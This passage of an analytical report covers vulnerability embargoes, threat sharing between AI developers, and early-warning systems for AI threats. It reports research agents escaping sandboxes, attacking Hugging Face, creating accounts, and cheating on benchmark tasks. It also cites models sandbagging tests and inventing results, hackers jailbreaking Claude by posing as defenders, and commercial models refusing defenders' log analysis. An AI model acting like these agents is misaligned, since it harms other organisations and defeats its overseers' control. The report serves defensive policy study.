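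Every additional recipient gains time to prepare but might also leak the secret. If n recipients each have a probability q of leaking, and their leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 50 recipients and a 1% chance each, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. The table shows how the chance changes with the group's size and its members' reliability.

| Recipients | 1% chance each | 0.2% chance each |
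|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 33.0% |

A maintainer should tell another recipient about a flaw early if the benefit of letting it prepare exceeds the expected cost of the leak risk it adds. Suppose a leak would do $100 million of damage and the first recipient adds a 1% chance of one, an expected cost of $1 million. A hosting company that could prevent $5 million of damage by preparing early should get early notice, but a small business that could prevent $20,000 should not.

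Telling people in stages also lowers the chance of a leak. Suppose the embargo lasts eight weeks and each recipient's 1% risk of leaking is spread evenly over that time. If all 50 know from the start, the chance is 39.5%. If ten know from the start and the other 40 learn only in the last week, it falls to about 14%. This supports OpenAI's plan to widen the group late, provided that one week is enough for those told later to prepare.

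These calculations leave out people who hear about the flaw second-hand. One of the first people to post the PHP catalogue numbers was a self-employed consultant with no connection to the organisations involved. He said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her contact had told her the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The risk of telling one recipient therefore includes the risk that anyone they tell will leak the flaw. Each message should state the embargo and its end date, so that second-hand recipients see them too.

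An attacker may also discover the flaw without a leak. If the chance of this is 1% a week, it reaches about 8% over eight weeks, and at 5% a week it reaches 34%. Two groups of defenders identified the cause of the PHP flaw on the same day, which suggests that capable AI tools can make independent discovery much more likely. Amazon could not tell how the attacker on 17 October had learned of the flaw. As these tools spread, long embargoes will become riskier even if every recipient keeps the secret.

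### Who can end an embargo early?

Chainguard had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update at the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised for releasing it more than six hours early but said he believed attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws. Others involved disputed his evidence, and he called the standard for releasing a patch early a "grey area", according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, which relays a POLITICO report.

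An early patch protects the people who can install it but may endanger everyone else. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* explains that attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed, often within hours of a release. Fastly adds that a filter installed across a large network can also reveal a flaw, because attackers can see which requests it blocks. Fastly competes with other companies that sell such filters, so it has a commercial interest in criticising those that installed theirs first, but the technical point is sound.

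The PHP team had said it might release the patch early if details became public or attackers began using the flaws, according to Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026). So Lorenc acted on a reason the maintainers accepted, and Amazon's later finding gives his suspicion some support. But he told the group only after releasing the patch. He could have given the maintainers his evidence and asked them to move up the release for everyone. This requires someone with the authority to change the date to be reachable at any hour, which may be hard for a small project.

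The early release and the other leaks probably did less damage than people feared. ITPro reported that about three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The flaws were difficult to exploit on real systems. More attacks have since come to light. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that suspected China-linked hackers had breached a network affiliated with the US government.

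### When findings outnumber the people who can fix them

AI can find flaws much faster than most open-source projects can repair them. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Between July and October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and also handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* reports that the project fixed another 18 flaws on 19 November, seven of them critical.

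If finders report 30 real flaws a month to a project that can fix 20, the project will have 60 unrepaired flaws after six months. A new report will then wait about three months if the maintainers work in order. A finder with a 90-day deadline would start publishing flaws before anyone had repaired them. Extending the deadline would avoid this, but it would also give attackers more time to find the same flaws.

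Maintainers can shorten the wait for fixes to the worst flaws by dealing with them first. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a vulnerability in PHP* that attackers have historically used only about 5–6% of known vulnerabilities. He adds that the time between a flaw's public demonstration and its use in attack tools has fallen from one or two months to hours or days. Ranking flaws well is therefore worthwhile, but maintainers now have less time to correct a ranking that is too low.

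Finders can also do more of the checking and fixing. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme for open-source software, security engineers help to write patches and check findings before maintainers see them. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that takes part, reports that the programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in its first week and produced 64 proposed code changes. These changes save maintainers time, but somebody who knows the project still has to check that each one is safe.

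PHP's developers had several possible repairs and could not agree on one, so extra engineers would not have fully solved the problem. The foundation has called this a structural failure of decision-making and resources. It is changing its procedures so that developers can settle such disputes by majority vote and leaders can step in earlier. AI companies that send a project many findings could reasonably help pay for the people who make these decisions, as well as for the search for flaws.

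A patch protects only the people who install it. Cybernews, citing the security firm Censys, reported that more than half of the roughly 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched a month after the PHP release. The number is uncertain because many servers hide their version, and some suppliers patch old versions without changing the version number. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received routine support, although the project made an exception and published patches for some of those versions.

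OpenAI has suggested that permanent internet-wide scanning could eventually alert the owners of vulnerable sites or patch their systems automatically. Alerts seem the safer place to start, because an automatic patch could break a website that depends on the old version, and a system that could change millions of servers would be a valuable target for attackers.

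## How do rival developers and incident responders share threat information?

When an AI developer bans an attacker's account, the attacker can open an account with a rival that knows nothing about the attack. Rival developers therefore have a reason to warn each other.

Suppose an attacker uses three companies' models and each company has a 40% chance of noticing. If the companies share what they find, each one's chance of learning about the attacker rises from 40% to about 78% (1 − 0.6^3), because only one of them has to notice. With six companies, it would be about 95%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each company detects attacks independently and can recognise the attacker from another's description.

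Sharing also spreads mistakes. If each of the three companies has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a particular security researcher, the chance that at least one does so is about 3%, and the researcher could then lose all three accounts. A company that receives a warning should check its own evidence before it bans anyone.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main arrangement between rivals is the voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that they may exchange:

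- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison a model's training data
- **Threats** of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it, including who the attackers may be and how they operate
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action

Members may use the information they receive only for nine safety and security purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards, detecting threats and preparing for incidents. A company may train its model on a rival's jailbreak reports to close a safety gap, but not to improve its product in general.

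The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Competition law was one obstacle, because regulators may suspect that rivals who pool information are also coordinating their business plans. Trade secrets were another, because a developer that warns that its unreleased model can break into hardened systems also tells its competitors what it is about to sell.

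The legal position is still uncertain. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Export controls restrict the transfer of information that could help someone build a weapon, so a developer could break the law by describing a dangerous test result in too much detail.

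### What the agreement has achieved

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on dual-use prompts, which are biology or cybersecurity requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May the Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members.

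Outsiders can't check these claims because the Forum has not published how many warnings its members sent, how quickly they sent them or how many led to a change. The Forum is understandably reluctant to describe individual jailbreaks, but totals would reveal very little to an attacker.

One reported use of information sharing concerns distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that credits Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April 2026 to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models. Meserole told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, so the companies have a safety reason to share this information. But they also want to stop competitors from copying their products. Antitrust guidance would help most in cases like this, and Meserole specifically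 asked for more clarity about distillation.

In 2026, one important warning appears not to have been shared under the agreement. OpenAI's staff noticed agents crossing their boundaries in May, but other developers found similar incidents of their own only after the Hugging Face breach became public in July. Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the Forum. OpenAI may have sent a warning that the others didn't act on, but a simpler explanation is that it never sent one, since the warning did not reach even the company's own incident leaders.

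In February, the Forum planned to try sharing threat information with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Including them would help because an attacker banned by all six members can still turn to a developer outside the group.

### What a useful alert contains

A rival developer needs to know how an attacker got past a model's safeguards. Incident responders need to know what to look for in their own systems. A useful alert gives them:

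- indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as server names, network addresses and account names
- the time at which each trace appeared
- any passwords or access keys that the attacker may hold
- the attacker's methods, in enough detail for responders to recognise them
- how certain the sender is, who else may see the alert and whom to call with questions

The alert should go to the affected organisation's security team, and to the hosting company or software supplier if either has to act. National response teams can pass it on to organisations the sender does not know. Within hours, responders can cancel stolen keys, block connections, isolate machines and save logs before they are overwritten. In the first hours of 20 July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents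 had used to exchange messages.

Sharing network addresses may be less useful against AI agents than against human attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes agents working from many short-lived sandboxes and repeatedly moving the servers that controlled the attack. The agents may have abandoned every address in an alert by the time it reaches other organisations. Details of stolen keys and the attacker's methods remain useful for longer.

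### Anthropic's warning about Chinese hackers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

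Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and working with the authorities. It also told industry partners. The public learned of the group on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic detected it.

The report does not name the authorities, partners or victims that Anthropic notified, or give the dates when it notified them. An organisation could have heard on the first day or the tenth. That delay could matter a lot, because in the report's examples Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and another two to six hours to extract and sort a database. Human operators spent at most half an hour on both tasks together.

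Banning the hackers' Claude accounts could not remove the hackers from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the hackers had handed their access to other teams for longer operations. Only the victims could cancel the stolen passwords and remove any hidden accounts, so they needed a warning even after the ban.

Anthropic had good reason to check Claude's claims before notifying the targeted organisations, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its success or invented results, including passwords that did not work. If Anthropic had forwarded these claims unchecked, some organisations would have searched for thefts that never happened. But a short warning about an attempted attack would have required much less checking than a confirmed list of stolen data.

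The public report contains no indicators of compromise, so an organisation that Anthropic did not contact could not use it to search its own logs. Anthropic may have given the indicators to its partners privately. The indicators might also have had limited value, because the hackers relied mostly on security-testing tools that many legitimate testers use.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on 26 November to request testimony, and the company's Logan Graham appeared at a hearing in December. Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst (2025) wrote to the national cyber director, the White House official who coordinates cyber policy, and urged him to keep coordinating with Congress and other federal agencies.

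Anthropic has continued to publish reports on misuse. Malpedia, a public catalogue of threat research, links 37 of Anthropic's codes for threat groups to the company's September 2026 report. Stable codes help responders tell whether two reports describe the same attacker, although they work best if other companies adopt them or publish a list of equivalent names.

### Who responded to the Hugging Face breach

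The response to the Hugging Face breach involved at least nine organisations, besides the police and OpenAI's outside lawyers.

| Organisation | What it did |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Detected the intrusion, rebuilt its servers, hired forensic specialists and told the police |
| OpenAI | Stopped the tests, traced its agents' actions and contacted affected companies |
| CrowdStrike, a security company | Checked OpenAI's main findings |
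| METR and Redwood Research | Studied why the agents behaved as they did |
| JFrog, the developer of Artifactory | Fixed the flaws that the agents had exploited |
| Modal, a cloud company | Confirmed that its own platform was secure after agents took over a customer's application |
| An unnamed hosting service | Hosted the account where agents had stored stolen keys and attack files |
| The Dutch national cybersecurity centre | Warned other Artifactory users |

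OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations on 20 July by comparing clues such as the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the account on the unnamed hosting service. Hugging Face had not included any of these clues in its public announcement.

Hugging Face may already have had the server name when OpenAI contacted it as a customer on 17 July. If it did, and had passed the name on, OpenAI might have recognised its own server before the agents read hundreds of its secrets on 19 July. Hugging Face had little reason to suspect OpenAI at that point, but it could have privately asked every major developer whether they recognised the name. The Forum's agreement offered no easy way to do this because only members could share information through it, and Hugging Face is not a member.

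One warning to a software supplier can protect many organisations. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws, and JFrog repaired its cloud service and told customers who run their own copies to upgrade. Nationaal Cyber Security Centrum's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), a Dutch government advisory dated 31 July, warned a wider audience.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises the speed of this work and says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the "first security event". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline, in which agents took control of Artifactory in June, unless JFrog was counting from a late stage of the incident.

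Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July, a longer period than the week described in press coverage. They studied the agents' behaviour, so their work does not settle whether OpenAI's managers should have acted sooner.

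### When safeguards block the defenders

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened from logs of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said had refused "a large part of that work".

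Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With it, Hugging Face finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, it also avoided sending the stolen passwords in its logs to another company.

Developers can't solve this problem by letting a model help anyone who claims to be a defender. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. Hugging Face acknowledged that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

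It would be better for developers to verify defenders before an emergency. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme and Anthropic's Project Glasswing already give selected defenders more access to advanced models. A small hospital is unlikely to apply in advance, but the security company it calls after a break-in could hold verified access on behalf of all its clients. Hugging Face recommends that organisations also choose and test a model they can run themselves, so they can keep working if a commercial service refuses their requests. Smaller organisations may lack the hardware for this.

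### What governments offer

Governments have built several channels for AI threat information, but most are voluntary. The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has checklists for companies that want to tell the agency about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Many industries have an ISAC, which collects warnings about cyberattacks and passes them to its members. The AI centre would serve operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. Nearly a year later, Meserole still pointed Congress to the established ISACs and advised it to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones.

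The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has voluntary arrangements with many frontier developers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and publishes some results, including an assessment of GPT-5.5's cyber abilities in April 2026. Both can warn a developer about dangers its own tests missed, but neither is a round-the-clock emergency service for organisations under attack.

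| Channel | Who can use it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six developers | Operating since March 2025; wider membership still planned in May 2026 |
| CISA's AI playbook | Any company, voluntarily | Published in January 2025 |
| AI-ISAC | Critical infrastructure operators | Announced as a plan in July 2025 |
| CAISI | Developers with voluntary arrangements | Operating in June 2026 |
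| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that give it access to their models | Operating in April 2026 |
| AI threat fusion centre | The US government and cleared company staff | Proposed in July 2026 |

### The proposal for an AI threat fusion centre

Rebecca Hersman, a GovAI researcher who used to direct the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that these channels leave out classified information. She proposes a permanent centre where intelligence agencies and AI developers would exchange secrets about who is trying to misuse AI and how, beginning with biological threats.

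Developers would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and worrying test results, without handing over identifiable user logs. The agencies would provide intelligence about real attackers, and the centre would test models against it. The centre would need secure computers and staff with security clearances. It would issue versions of its findings without the most sensitive details for employees who lack clearance.

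Such intelligence could fill an important gap in developers' risk estimates, which depend partly on how many groups are trying to make biological weapons. Developers can only guess at that number, but intelligence agencies may have evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers biological weapons, and its members have used it to develop guidance on biological prompts. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) also describes a three-level scheme for deciding who should see the results of biological safety tests. Hersman's claim that biology, unlike cybersecurity, has no organised channels between government and industry is therefore too strong if it means that nobody shares information about biological risks. But these arrangements are mainly among companies and give developers no access to classified intelligence, so Hersman's narrower point about secret information is sound.

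Hersman and Meserole disagree less than they seem to. Meserole was discussing cybersecurity, where building on trusted relationships is probably faster than creating a new institution. Hersman accepts that CAISI and the Forum can do useful work, but she doesn't think existing bodies have the legal powers, secure systems or cleared staff for classified exchanges. The government could test her claim cheaply by giving a small group at CAISI clearances and a secure room, then seeing what the group still could not do.

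Getting developers to trust the government may be harder than providing secure rooms. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models for more than two weeks over a disputed jailbreak. After that, a developer may hesitate to bring the government a worrying test result. Hersman therefore wants rules that stop officials from using shared information to punish a company, and legal protection for companies that share in good faith. Staffing also limits sharing, because clearances take a long time and usually go only to US citizens, while many AI researchers come from other countries.

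### Can sharing stay private without hiding danger?

The Forum worries that companies will say less if sharing a warning can trigger a duty to report. This can happen even when the law does not mention sharing. If a developer in California reads a rival's warning, searches its own logs and finds a break-in that meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, it has to report the break-in, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the developer not search.

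But companies could use private sharing to avoid scrutiny. Six developers could know about a serious weakness while governments, smaller developers and the public knew nothing. Outsiders would not find out whether a member had held back a warning or ignored one. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki shows this worry is reasonable.

Lawmakers can address both worries by basing the duty to report on the event itself. Sending or receiving a warning would create no new duty and would not count as an admission of fault, but a company would still have to report a serious incident even if it had already told its rivals. The protections Hersman proposes should follow the same principle. Officials could be barred from using a company's warning as evidence against it, but they should remain free to investigate the same event with evidence they obtain elsewhere, so that a reckless company cannot protect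 itself by sharing everything.

The Forum could also publish yearly figures on how many warnings members sent, how long they took, how many led to a repair and how many reached a government. An independent auditor could check a confidential sample. The audit would also help members, because it could show competition regulators that the companies were exchanging safety information and not business plans.

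## What can an early-warning system achieve?

However quickly developers share a warning, it can prevent harm only if somebody still has time to act on it. The lead time, which runs from the first detectable sign of a danger to the harm, must be long enough for people to notice the sign, decide what to do and put a defence in place:

lead time > time to detect + time to decide + time to defend.

### How much time is there?

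When a developer finds a dangerous ability in its newest model, the lead time depends largely on how soon other people have a model with the same ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. Once an open-weight model with the ability is released, no company can withdraw the model or monitor how people use it.

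Four months is about 120 days. If the developer takes 14 days to confirm the ability and the government takes another seven to choose a response (both figures are invented), about 99 days are left for the defence.

| Defence | Time it takes | Ready within 99 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one serious software flaw | About 14 days on average | Yes |
| Patching it and giving users time to install the patch | About 59 days | Yes |
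| Patching PHP | 71 days, with more than half of exposed servers still unpatched a month later | Only for people who installed it promptly |
| Developing a vaccine as fast as Pfizer and BioNTech did for COVID-19 | About 11 months | No |

The 14-day average comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the company's programme for finding software flaws. The average presumably covers only flaws that have already been patched, so the typical wait for a patch is probably longer. The second row adds the about 45 days that finders customarily wait after a patch before publishing the details.

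Medical defences are much slower. Scientists published the coronavirus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine that December. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a goal of developing a vaccine in 100 days, which would almost fit, but people would still have to make and distribute the doses. Vaccine developers also can't start until they know which pathogen they are fighting, and they can't learn that from a test showing that a model can help to design pathogens. For biological threats, an early warning is therefore more useful for preventing an attack than for preparing a vaccine, for instance by holding back the model or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

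The four-month figure is an average, and a particular ability may spread faster or slower. Theft of a model's weights could reduce the lead time to almost nothing, but a developer that finds the ability during training may gain extra weeks or months before anyone outside the company can use it.

### When there are thousands of flaws to fix

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an attempt to use such a lead. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. About 50 partners had access at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June. If the four-month estimate applied to this ability, the defenders' lead would have ended in early August.

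Anthropic has also itself used its models to search open-source software. The May figures below come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
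| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if nobody reported new ones.

The true situation is probably better than this. Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and maintainers can fix the worst flaws first. About 63% of the reports went to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, so some may be false. The totals also aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November count (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

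Outsiders have had trouble checking the figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote of the May update that there was "something fishy about the data", and he objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The November dashboard partly addresses this objection. For each finding, it includes a cryptographic fingerprint that outsiders can later compare with the published details to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. It also gives severity ratings for reported flaws, but outsiders can't check those ratings until Anthropic publishes the details.

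Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. The same four-month lead may therefore give a large bank enough time to patch its own software but be far too short for the open-source software it also depends on.

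### A clearinghouse for dangerous abilities

The most detailed design for using this lead time adapts coordinated disclosure, a practice used for software flaws, to the abilities of AI models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a central office that would receive reports of dual-use capabilities and pass them to people who can respond. These capabilities could seriously threaten public safety or security but may also help defenders.

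Their system has three roles. Finders, such as developers, government testers and independent researchers, discover the ability. A coordinator, preferably a government office, collects the reports and sorts them by urgency. Defenders act on the reports. They could include government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make synthetic DNA. Each type of threat would have its own working group of defenders, led by a named agency.

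Suppose a developer discovers, midway through training, that a model can take control of a type of pump that many water companies use. The report might travel as follows:

1. **Day 0.** The developer restricts access to the model and tells the coordinator what the model did, how reliably it did it and who can use it.
2. **Day 2.** The coordinator rates the report as urgent and sends it to the working group for cyber threats, led by CISA.
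3. **Day 9.** Government testers repeat the result. Because an attack could cut off water supplies, CISA alerts the National Security Council.
4. **Day 14.** The group brings in the pump's manufacturer and several large water companies. It also asks other developers to test their models for the same ability.
5. **Day 60.** The manufacturer finishes a patch, with help from the model that found the weakness.
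6. **Day 110.** Most water companies have installed the patch or disconnected the pumps they can't update.

The defenders finish ten days before the 120-day lead runs out. If the manufacturer had needed another month, many pumps would still have been vulnerable, even though everyone had followed the procedure. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar scenario for critical infrastructure, in which the US adversary takes a year to develop a comparable model, about three times as long as the lead here.

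The design also works only if potential attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. The coordinator therefore tells only the people who need to know at each stage. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model might escape human control, the developer's security must be strong enough to contain it.

Running the coordinator would be cheap by government standards. Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, estimate that 15 staff and $8 million a year would be enough to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At the upper end, each report would get about three and a half days of one employee's time, which is enough to sort reports but not to repeat a difficult experiment or organise a national response. The budget leaves out the defenders' costs, which would probably be much larger.

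Kraprayoon and colleagues argue that governments need reports about abilities as well as incidents, because an incident report can arrive only after something has gone wrong. The state laws on critical safety incidents leave this gap because they don't require developers to report worrying test results.

The evidence for the design comes from a review of existing arrangements and interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Many warned that definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. A company might then report everything to avoid punishment, or report too little because it wasn't sure the law would protect it. O'Brien and colleagues changed their plan substantially after the interviews, but they didn't measure whether such a system would get warnings to defenders in time. The plan also relied on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order that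 the US government has since revoked.

### A version for models used inside companies

Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and few rules cover purely internal use. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) adapts the 2024 design to these models. Companies would report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches, and failures of alignment such as hidden goals. Working groups would prepare responses in advance, and a group handling a possible loss of control would have to be independent of the company that reported it.

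Mehta also borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Under the proposal, riskier AI models would need more testing, stronger isolation or more outside audits. A measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk would estimate how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach.

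Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach of 0.05 has a compute at risk of 4. If the company connects the model to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, its compute at risk increases to 40 and the company must add safeguards.

An assessor would probably have given a very low reach score to the OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, because it ran in sandboxes and was not meant for release. That score would have been badly wrong, since the model broke into other companies' systems. Mehta anticipates part of this problem by setting a minimum reach for highly capable models, but describes the minimum as small. An assessor should instead estimate what the model could reach if its sandbox failed.

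Two other measures are the number of hours experts have spent attacking a model and how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. An hour of testing would count for more if the tester was independent and had full access to the model. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours of testing by independent testers who could only send the model questions would count as 20 hours.

The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies, such as the same kind of jailbreak working on several companies' models within a short period. This might have helped in 2026, when agents from several developers entered other organisations' systems. But the coordinator can compare only incidents that companies have noticed.

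Mehta has written the formulas and worked through a numerical example but has run no experiments. The paper proposes exercises in which teams respond to a simulated theft or loss of control, with and without the new system, to see which response is faster. Mehta acknowledges that until someone runs these exercises, the scores may give a false impression of precision. Companies could also choose favourable assumptions to lower their scores, as banks have done. Mehta proposes that they publish a second score, calculated from standard tables, so that outsiders can see the difference.

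### How much warning do capability tests give?

Both designs depend on somebody noticing the danger, and capability tests can reveal it before anyone uses a model to cause harm. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out an attack like the Hugging Face breach. The tests gave some warning of what the models could do, but they couldn't show that OpenAI's agents would attack another company without instructions.

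An early-warning test cannot detect further improvement once a model can complete all of it. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks from beginning to end. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-6 Astra by building a new test from recently disclosed flaws, but developers need time to build such tests, and models keep improving in the meantime.

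Models may also recognise a test and change their behaviour. Mehta cites two studies from 2024 as evidence that leading models can sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on evaluations they recognise. A low score would therefore be least trustworthy for a model capable enough to recognise a test.

Scores can be too high as well. OpenAI found that most of its agents had already obtained the correct answers to their ExploitGym tasks by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because, after reading the test's published paper and code, they believed the grader would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra attacks didn't raise their scores. Somebody looking only at the final scores would have missed the useful warning, which was in how the agents worked.

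It is also hard to predict how a model will behave in one setting from a test in another. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A test without these protections shows what might happen if an attacker removed them, but may greatly overstate the danger from ordinary use. A good result for the public product is likewise weak evidence of how the research model behaves when staff run it without protections.

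Even an accurate measure of ability doesn't predict how much harm will follow, because that depends on the attackers and the defences. After the PHP release, for instance, there were millions of attempted attacks but few confirmed break-ins in the first three weeks.

### Would better monitoring have caught the breach?

Monitoring can reveal what a model is doing, including behavior that no test was designed to find. OpenAI claimed in August 2026 that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have caught the agents' early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

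With a day's warning, responders could have stopped the agents many hours before the breach, even if they had been as slow as on 19 July, when they took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Hugging Face would have needed far more than a day to find and repair all the flaws the agents later used. Monitoring is therefore most useful when the developer controls the model and can turn it off. A developer can't turn off a copy of an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded.

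The claim is weaker evidence than it may seem, because OpenAI already had the monitoring technology before the breach. It was monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it wasn't running those monitors on the tests involved.

OpenAI also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor may do much worse on the next incident than on the one that helped to shape it. Outsiders would also need to know the false-alarm rate to judge the result, because a monitor that flagged every test would have caught the breach too. OpenAI did not give that rate when it announced the result.

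A fairer trial would use incidents that the monitors' designers have never seen. An independent team could plant simulated misbehaviour among ordinary runs, without telling the staff who watch the alerts, and measure how much they caught and how quickly. Some of the simulated agents should say little about their plans. In July the agents often described quite openly what they were doing, and one wrote "Bingo" when it gained control of a system. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning will be less useful if future models reveal less of it.

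People outside the company can also detect threats. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts by 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the site. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that he and other researchers thought this resembled a search for ways to break in, although they had no evidence that it succeeded. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers said the probing seemed to go beyond what the company had described. The researchers could detect the activity because the agents had left traces on a public website, but they did so only after the July breach.

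### What do incident databases catch?

Public databases collect incidents from many companies, so researchers can count them and look for patterns. But an incident usually enters a database too late for anyone to prevent it, because somebody must publish it first. The German wiki and Medicare cases, for example, each took about three months to become public.

A database may still help prevent the next incident. After OpenAI's breakout became public, other developers looked for similar ones and found them, and a searchable record could prompt such checks long after news coverage ends. But databases built from public reports miss whatever companies keep private. They will also record few near misses and almost no dangerous abilities that nobody has used yet.

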